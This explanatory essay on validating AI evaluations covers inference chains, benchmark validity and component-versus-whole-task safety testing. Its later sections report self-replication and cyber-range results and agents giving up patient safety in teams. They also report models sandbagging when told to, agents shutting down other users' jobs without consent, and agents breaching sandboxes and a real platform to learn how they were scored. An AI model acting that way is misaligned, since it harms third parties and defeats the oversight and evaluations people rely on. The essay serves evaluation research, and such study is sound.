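If the insurer runs this test on travel claims and each agent leads on the type of claim that suits it, the component scores have correctly predicted the composite test results. But every claim in the test came from the insurer's archive. The sixth premise is that success on such a test means success in deployment, and archived claims alone can't establish that.

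### Validation as a chain of inferences

Specialists in educational testing have a standard way of laying out this kind of argument. In an account that Michael Kane published in 2013, validating a score means writing down the series of inferences that leads from the score to its use, then checking the assumptions behind each one. If a claims agent settles 75% of 500 archived claims correctly, the series might be:

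1. The scoring is right, so the agent really did settle 75% of these claims correctly.
2. The agent would settle about 75% of the other archived claims correctly.
3. It will settle about 75% of live claims correctly.
4. The insurer should therefore let it draft settlements for staff to approve.

Each inference needs its own evidence. A second adjuster can check the scoring by marking the same answers. The insurer needs a random sample of the archive to draw conclusions about the rest of it, and a trial on live claims to find out whether the result extends to them. The decision to use the agent also depends on values, such as how many wrong payments the insurer will accept in return for speed.

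According to Reynolds, Kane holds that a more ambitious claim needs more support, and that strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another. The 75% figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Testing 50,000 archived claims would cut this to 0.2 points, but it wouldn't show whether live customers exaggerate.

A larger archive doesn't help because several descriptions of the agent's ability fit the same results, a point Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Staff chased up missing receipts before closing each file, so the archived claims all have complete paperwork. An agent that does well on them may be good at settling claims in general, or only at settling claims with complete paperwork. The second description gives no reason to expect it to do well on a live claim with a missing receipt.

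### Sound studies that don't connect

Kane's method works best when one person writes out the whole argument. In AI evaluation, one organization often tests a model, another builds a product on it, and a third studies the people who use the product. Reynolds warns that these studies may all be sound and still not support a conclusion together. If Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, then

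Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the longer inference that goes through C₁ and then C₂.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. Neither result measures how often the product's search misses a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow. The first test involved no searching, and the second result covers only made-up citations. If the search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and nothing in the memo reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect, even though both original results are true.

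To find such gaps, Reynolds proposes an audit that compares what one study ends with and what the next one starts from. They have to match in five respects:

| What has to match | In a benchmark study | In a law firm's own study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a search index, prompts and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written from set templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's records |
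| Conditions | A fixed prompt and scoring method | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether an answer is correct | Whether the final memo has a serious defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both studies are about "legal tasks", but they differ in every row. A connection between them is still possible, but someone has to supply evidence for the missing step. For instance, the firm could try several products on the same requests and check whether those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective memos.

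### When the studies match and the prediction is still wrong

Even when all five rows match, the assumptions behind the studies also have to be compatible, and the uncertainty in one result has to carry over into the next.

Suppose two research systems each draft 1,000 memos. System A, which has the higher benchmark score, produces 100 defective drafts, and system B produces 300. Lawyers reviewing all the memos catch 360 of the 400 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 10 defective memos will remain from A and 30 from B. But A may mostly omit cases, which reviewers find hard to notice, while B mostly invents citations, which they notice easily. If they catch 72 of A's defective drafts and 288 of B's, the overall rate is still 90%, but 28 defective memos remain from A and only 12 from B, so the prediction ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

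The general formula locates the mistake. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The benchmark study gives the last term, the chance of each kind of draft at a given score. The review study gives only P(Z | D), the chance of each final result for a given draft, averaged over systems. P(Z | D) can safely replace P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score doesn't help predict the final result once the state of the draft is known. In the example it does help, because the score is correlated with the type of defect.

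One could object that this is just another mismatch, since "defect" described the outcome too crudely. Reynolds accepts this and would let an evaluator fix it by recording omissions and made-up citations separately. But the evaluator still has to suspect that the type of defect matters, and comparing the descriptions of the two studies won't give them a reason to.

Accounting for uncertainty in the component estimates can also change a conclusion. If 10% of drafts are defective and reviewers catch 90% of the defects, 1% of final memos are defective. But if the data also fit defect rates from 8% to 12% and catch rates from 85% to 95%, the final rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%. A firm that accepts at most 1% defective memos can't tell from these studies whether the product is good enough.

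### Legal research, measured and imagined

Companies that sell legal research software have made an unsupported inference of this sort, from the quality of a database to the quality of the answers. Their products search a trusted legal database before answering, and on that basis one company promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". As Reynolds reports, Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that companies gave no empirical evidence for such claims. In a preregistered test, they found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools both hallucinated (gave false or unsupported information) on more than 17% of queries, and that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The 17% figure covers only the tools' answers, not a lawyer's finished work.

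Reynolds invents an employment law group in Ontario, and all of its results, to illustrate what better evidence would look like. The group wants a product to draft memos on two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. It takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the cases that each memo must cite. The product drafts every memo twice, the second time with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of its search results. Other lawyers review the drafts, and scorers who don't know which version they are reading count the defects before and after the review.

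The group also sets its standard in advance. It must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect, and no final memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source.

| Request and search results (invented data) | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
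| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

One defective memo in 200 is compatible with a true defect rate of up to 2.35%, which meets the standard. Two are compatible with a rate of up to 3.11%, so it remains unclear whether the standard is met, even though the observed rate is only 1%. Review fixes nearly all the defective termination memos but leaves about a third of the defective notice memos unchanged. If the group had pooled its two kinds of ordinary request, it would have found defects in 4.75% of final memos, nearly ten times the rate for one kind and about half the rate for the other.

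The trial would justify using the product for termination clauses, with the same software and the same review. It wouldn't show that the model's benchmark score had predicted anything, because the product has only one score, which is the same for all 400 requests. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the group's own trial takes the place of the benchmark instead of confirming it. Such a trial is often enough for a firm with one product and one decision to make. A developer who wants to claim that the benchmark predicts legal work needs results from several products on the same requests.

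An evaluator can also misuse the method by narrowing a failed claim until it passes, for example by excluding the requests that went badly. Committing to the claim in advance makes this harder, but doesn't guarantee that the claim is broad enough to be useful.

### Whether the audit adds anything to Kane

A complete argument of Kane's kind would already include the assumption that two studies concern the same product, cases and outcome, and validating the argument would mean checking that assumption. Non-composition then looks like a new name for an old requirement, and Reynolds concedes that it fills no gap in Kane's theory. However, Kane's rule about weak links assumes that the inferences form a chain, and when different organizations carry out the studies, an evaluator has to first establish that they do. Writing down each study's object, population, conditions, outcome and period makes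 this check routine.

The concession settles the theoretical question, but we still don't know whether the audit leads to better decisions in practice. Reynolds's examples are mostly constructed, and finding out would require comparing evaluators who use the audit with evaluators who don't. The audit has one clear advantage over advice to "check validity" in that a clerk can fill in most of it, though someone who knows the field still has to work out which differences matter.

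### What counts as doing the job

Of the five rows in the audit, researchers have studied the outcome the longest. Campbell and colleagues used 30 soldiers' tasks to illustrate that a test's validity depends on how the Army measures performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives military figures for this effect. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with both a written and a hands-on test, aptitude scores predicted written tests of job knowledge better than they predicted hands-on performance.

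Part of the reason may be that the aptitude tests were also multiple-choice tests on paper, so anyone who was good at such tests had an advantage on both. Psychologists call it criterion contamination when a measure of performance picks up something that isn't part of the job. The opposite fault, criterion deficiency, is leaving out something that is part of the job. A written test for mechanics has both faults if it rewards vocabulary and doesn't test whether they can use tools.

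The measures of performance also agreed poorly with one another. In nine Army jobs, hands-on scores had correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 with the written tests, but only 0.18 to 0.28 with ratings of job performance. A correlation of 0.28 means that the two measures share about 8% of their variation.

*A Confirmatory Test of a Model of Performance Determinants* (McCloy, Campbell and Cudeck, 1994) offers a theory that may explain the disagreement. It traces performance to knowing what to do, having the skill to do it, and choosing to do it. Written tests depend mostly on knowledge, hands-on tests also require skill, and motivation can affect ratings of everyday work the most. If the theory is right, the measures differ because they capture different parts of performance, and more data will not make them agree.

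Which aptitude test predicts performance best can depend on how performance is measured. For Marine riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical aptitude predicted the written test about equally well, but technical aptitude best predicted the hands-on test. The results also depend on how the hands-on test weights its tasks. A general aptitude score had a correlation of 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with firing a rifle, so giving navigation more weight would make aptitude look like a better predictor. The National Research Council therefore advises checking whether the hands-on test represents the job before using it as the standard for other measures.

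The aptitude tests had some predictive value whichever measure the researchers used. Scores on the military's general qualification test correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs studied, with a median correlation of 0.26 before correction. Among 7,093 service members, those with the highest scores did slightly better in their first year than those with the lowest scores did after more than three years.

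Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice. An insurer could count a claim as settled correctly if the payment matches the one on file, if an experienced adjuster approves it, or if the customer doesn't appeal. A customer who received too much won't appeal, so the last measure would make an agent that overpays look accurate. An evaluator who validates one automatically scored benchmark against another will probably overestimate how well the first predicts live work, for the same reason that one written test predicts another so well.

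### Caban's model of losses in testing

A composite test can itself distort the task it is supposed to represent. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, looks at tests of AI agents and identifies three places where this happens: the design of the tasks, the simulation of the people an agent deals with, and the scoring. In this model, the validity of the whole test is

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

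V₁ measures how closely the mix of test tasks matches the ideal mix for the ability in question. V₂ measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users agree with its results with real users. V₃ measures how closely the scoring agrees with an independent human standard. A test that loses 30% of its validity in task design, 20% in simulation and 25% in scoring keeps at most 42% of its validity (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

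Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. Multiplying the three numbers relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the three kinds of loss are independent, and that all three numbers measure the share of a signal that survives a stage.

Independence matters here for the same reason as for the steps of a claim. Imagine 100 test tasks, of which 30 have a flawed design, 20 an unrealistic simulated user and 25 a wrong score. If the faults are independent, about 42 tasks are free of all three (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). If the faults fall on the same tasks, 70 are, and this overlap is plausible when confusing tasks are also hard to simulate and score. On this simple reading, the product is not an upper limit on the share of sound tasks, though Caban holds that it remains one even when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and score the results.

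The three numbers aren't on the same scale either. V₁ is an overlap between two sets of tasks, while V₃ is usually a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement and can fall below zero, which would make the product meaningless. In a study that Caban cites, three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was −0.20.

Caban applied the model to four well-known benchmarks and got no total for any of them. Three score every answer by a fixed rule, such as running a set of software tests, so V₃ is undefined because there is no second scorer who could disagree. The fourth relies partly on a language model as a judge, and no one has published a comparison of that judge with human scorers.

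A fixed scoring rule can be consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France, which would always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." In a study of agents that use software tools, scoring by matching words agreed with human judges barely more than expected by chance (a coefficient of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single language model used as a judge reached 0.57, and agreement between the two human judges was 0.84. The word-matching scores could therefore have seemed objective but been useless as a guide to success.

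Even the factors that Caban could estimate are hard to combine. For τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, V₁ is 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. V₂ is 0.88, but comes from the retail tasks. Multiplying them would combine results from two different populations, which Reynolds's audit is meant to catch. The model is more useful for listing what to measure than for calculating a number.

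### Comparing tests with real users and behavior

Estimating V₂ requires a study with real people. Caban uses 2026 results from Seshadri and colleagues, who had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through τ-bench's retail tasks with an agent and compared the outcomes with those for simulated customers. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Success rates with simulated customers were lower than with real people on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct them.

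The error also varied with the customer's dialect. The calibration error, a measure of the gap between simulated and real success rates, was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom agents also succeeded less often. An insurer that tested its agent only on simulated customers could get a reasonable estimate for most claimants but a poor one for some of the people its agent serves worst. The participants were doing set tasks in a study, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them.

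A second comparison concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure attitudes in people. According to Reynolds's summary, ranking the models by questionnaire didn't reproduce their ranking by behavior on matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions, so a company that used the questionnaires to pick the least biased model would have tended to pick a worse one. The questionnaire results had still looked promising by the usual standards. Scores for sexism and racism were positively correlated (0.47), as theories about people predict, and the scores were moderately stable when the researchers changed the wording.

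Test scores have predicted a result closer to ordinary use in at least one case. The plain benchmark averages that Maimon and colleagues calculated closely matched people's ratings in Chatbot Arena. These scores probably predicted better than the questionnaires partly because the test and the outcome were similar. In both, a model answers questions in text and the answers are judged, whereas the questionnaires asked models to describe attitudes and the practical tasks measured conduct. The Arena result is still weak evidence of how well the claims agent will perform, because people can prefer a clear and friendly answer that gets the payment wrong.

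Average scores can also stay the same in new conditions while individual results change. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point because gains on some questions canceled losses on others, but the score on an individual question moved by nearly seven points on average. Live claims contain plenty of irrelevant text, so if an insurer used test results to decide which claims people should check, the agent's overall accuracy might stay the same while people checked the wrong claims. The insurer would need the developer's results for each question to notice this, and many developers publish only totals.

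A shadow trial, which Reynolds suggests as a step before full use, can provide more direct evidence. The agent processes live claims while staff settle them without acting on its output. Such a trial includes customers who exaggerate and policies that have just changed. It can't show whether staff would approve whatever the agent proposes, because nobody is relying on the agent yet. To measure that, the insurer has to let staff work with the proposals, then have independent adjusters recheck a random sample of the approved claims. If the developer updates the model, the insurer can keep its sampling plan and scoring rules, but it must retest both the agent's work and how well staff catch the new model's mistakes.

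## What component safety evaluations say about the whole task

Safety evaluators can seldom run a shadow trial like the insurer's. They can't let an agent attack a working hospital network to see how far it gets, so they test parts of a dangerous task, or a simulation of it, and reason from the results. They use such tests to support three quite different conclusions:

- The system lacks a skill that the harmful task requires, so it can't do the task.
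- The system has every skill that the task requires, so it can do the task or help someone do it.
- The system behaves safely in each part of its work, so it will behave safely in the whole.

### A missing skill as a barrier

Component tests are most useful for showing that a system can't do a task. A system can't complete a task more often than it completes the weakest necessary step, so if it always fails one necessary step, it always fails the task. The evaluator doesn't need a complete list of skills or a rule for combining their scores. Most errors that spoil a forecast of success don't affect this conclusion. For example, if the task also requires an unlisted skill, or if skills get worse inside it, the system is even less likely to succeed.

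The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a 2025 benchmark called RepliBench to track whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet without human help. RepliBench consists of 20 evaluations of component abilities, such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks that financial companies require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

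The weakest stage matters more than the average for this argument. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep their access. If the early and late stages had equal numbers of tests, a system that always passed the early ones and passed the late ones 20% of the time would average 60%, but it could complete the whole sequence at most 20% of the time. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

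The late stages soon stopped being hard. By May 2026, models in controlled tests could break into vulnerable computers, copy themselves onto them and start the copies running. A system that does this doesn't need to pay for a server or pass an identity check, so it could have copied itself even if it had failed those two evaluations. Evaluators work out which skills are necessary from the routes to harm that they can think of, but a missing skill rules out the task only if every possible route requires it. Some skills meet this condition, since no system can run elsewhere, for example, unless its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) get there somehow.

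A score of zero can also be misleading. If a system fails all ten attempts at a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that rate fails ten independent attempts about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ruling out a rate above 1% by the same 5% standard takes about 300 attempts, all failures. Even a 1% success rate can matter, since someone with 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

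A model's score can also depend on how well evaluators equip it. AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved system also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Token limits affect scores too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives results for six tasks that each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and always solved all six without the limit.

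A system might fail a test on purpose. AISI has confirmed that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, though by late 2025 it had not found any doing so unprompted.

Finally, a person or another system may supply the missing skill. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Erik Jones and colleagues, who found that people can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model completes reliably alone. A later model may also have the skill itself. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, leading models would reach the same success rate on tasks four times as long in less than ten months. An evaluator who concludes that a system can't do something should therefore state which tools and budget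 it had, and when to test again.

### Isolated cyber skills and complete attacks

Arguing that a system can do a task because it has the component skills requires a complete list of those skills and a correct rule for combining them. AISI's cyber tests are a good check on this argument because they measure the same models on both isolated skills and complete simulated attacks.

The isolated tests are mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which a system exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. To test complete attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

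AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model solved expert-level isolated tasks 73% of the time. It completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Treating every step as an expert-level task and multiplying the success rates would have predicted one complete attack in about 24,000 attempts. Using the lowest component score as the prediction, and taking that score to be 73%, would have predicted success in about seven of ten attempts. The first prediction was far too low, probably because many steps are easier than expert level and the agent can try again after a mistake. The second was too high because one persistent obstacle among the 32 steps is enough to stop an attack.

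AISI has since tested stronger models and built harder ranges:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
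| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Failing a composite task doesn't show which component skill the model lacks. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure wasn't evidence that it lacked industrial skills. A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower about a month later.

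By then the isolated tests could no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the longest isolated tasks, but completed the full attack in The Last Ones in only six and three attempts out of ten, respectively. The difference between the two could be chance, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

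A model can also rank higher on component tests than on the whole task. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. On 70 isolated tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Better planning software around the model might fix a planning problem, but probably wouldn't supply a missing skill.

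An evaluator can accept a much rougher prediction when asking whether an attack is possible at all than when estimating its success rate. Three successes in 10 attempts show that an attack is possible just as well as 10 in 10 do. According to AISI, a long run on the range costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could afford many failures if nobody noticed them. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The ranges AISI used in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

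Zero Energy is closer to a real company's network because it has stronger security controls and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's count as 12 out of 12. This direct evidence makes the component scores largely unnecessary for networks like the simulated one. The results don't extend to the public version of the model, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

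### AI help for novices in the laboratory

In biology, the worry is often that a model will help a person do something dangerous, so the whole task includes the person. In tests of the model alone, the best models by late 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. AISI also found that non-experts who used a model to write a laboratory plan for work with viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

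Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help lets novices do the physical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

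Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These advantages did not lead more people to complete all three core tasks, because hardly anyone in either group got through the hardest ones.

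The participants' chat records suggest one reason. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but on a harder task they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes a novice can't easily recognize. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a physical technique. Testing the model alone doesn't measure the novice's manual skill or judgment, and the task requires both.

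The trial had only nine complete workflows in total, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that excellent benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not mean a large increase in novices' success, but it is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of December 2026.

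AISI's internal studies were more worrying. They found that novices with AI help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This link could exist because the model helped them or because the most determined people asked more questions. In the 2025 trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at growing cells.

Computer-based trials can't show whether a model's help with separate tasks is enough to finish a whole project. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 47 people with a science background work on coding tasks and tasks for AI agents, but each typically completed only one, so this design can measure only how much a model helps with each task.

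### Why safety in each part doesn't add up

The argument that safe parts make a safe whole is about what a system tends to do (its dispositions), while the other two arguments are about what it can do when it tries (its capabilities). One clear success is enough to prove a capability, but even a thousand examples of good behavior only show how the system behaves in similar situations.

A missing skill also limits what the system can achieve, but there is no similar limit on harm. Suppose a burglar calls an insurer and asks three agents one question each. One agent confirms a customer's address, another lists the valuables on the home policy, and a third gives the dates on the travel policy. If the company allows each of these answers, every agent has followed the rules, but together they have told the burglar which house will be empty and what is in it. Adding up the agents' error rates gives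 an upper limit on the rate of ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't limit this kind of harm, because no agent made a mistake.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides an unusually clear example of this problem, though it involves lost work instead of harm. Nine agents each request a service from A, which can complete six jobs, or B, which can complete two. Suppose each agent picks A 72% of the time. If they choose independently, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If they all react the same way to the same signal, all nine pick A 72% of the time and complete six jobs, and all nine pick B the rest of the time and complete two. The average falls to 4.9, although each agent's rate of picking A is unchanged. In the experiment, two models chose each service at nearly the same rates whether or not the agents shared an input,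 but their groups' results differed markedly between the two conditions.

### Teams of agents that behave well alone

Srinivasan and colleagues asked a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% goal, costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

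Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern was different for a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company would have missed the problem if it had tested only single agents, and would have badly underestimated it for sepsis if it had tested teams only on the news task.

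Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Suppose a single agent tests the whole program 90% of the time. If nine team members each think this is someone else's job and do it only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does it is 61%. Agents in the real teams also fixed fewer of the problems they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

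This analysis doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers did not assign those behaviors at random. They also identified the behaviors using a language model that had access to each run's outcome. For the news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models.

The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one agent to oversee the safety of the whole system. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. All the models were from Anthropic. Both programming jobs forced a choice between two goals, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary work.

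Agents that serve different people have a further problem, because nobody has given them a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It tested 77 scenarios in four settings, using requests that a current model can handle alone so that failures would reflect poor coordination.

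In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Some models also interfered with other users' work. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank another agent's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A test with one agent and one user can't reveal this tendency because there is no other user's work to interfere with. Measuring only the group's total output could even make the interference look good, since runs with it usually scored higher.

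In another setting, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, one agent eventually had all the facts about the patient's urgency, but the patient still wasn't seen in time. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients and follow through raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The agents evidently had the necessary skills, so an evaluator would have to test the instructions and the division of work along with the model.

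### Incidents during evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers.

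A test of one isolated agent could not have measured how readily agents join an attack that others have begun. To find out how much the group mattered, researchers would have to give other agents the same task and access but no way to communicate.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident, which occurred while AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, they used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. In a closed simulation, the same models could not have reached anyone outside it, whatever their dispositions.

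Rare behavior is also easy to miss. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, an evaluator has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs and a 71% chance in 122. A company that runs the agent 100,000 times should expect about 1,000 harmful runs.

### When safety training carries over

Good behavior sometimes extends to situations quite unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

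Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. To interpret the score, an evaluator needs to know what the developer trained on or have a second test that differs from the training cases.

### What public benchmarks leave out

All three arguments work only if someone has tested the relevant skill or behavior. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions as evidence that public benchmarks contain nothing on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These capabilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

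The original analysis, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), is much narrower. It used a language model to sort questions from just six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About 89% of the questions came from two of the benchmarks, a test of school and professional knowledge and a test of social bias. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned the three loss-of-control capabilities.

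This is strong evidence about those six benchmarks, some of which are standard in developers' reports. But all six consist of questions and answers, so they are unlikely to test whether an agent can copy itself. RepliBench, which does test that, already existed when Prandi and colleagues published their analysis in August 2025. Coverage has grown since then. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes loss-of-control scenarios and discloses known gaps in its coverage.

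The narrower finding still limits what readers can conclude from a developer's published scores. High scores on the six benchmarks are no evidence that a system would accept human oversight, and low scores would not show that it lacked the skills to evade oversight.
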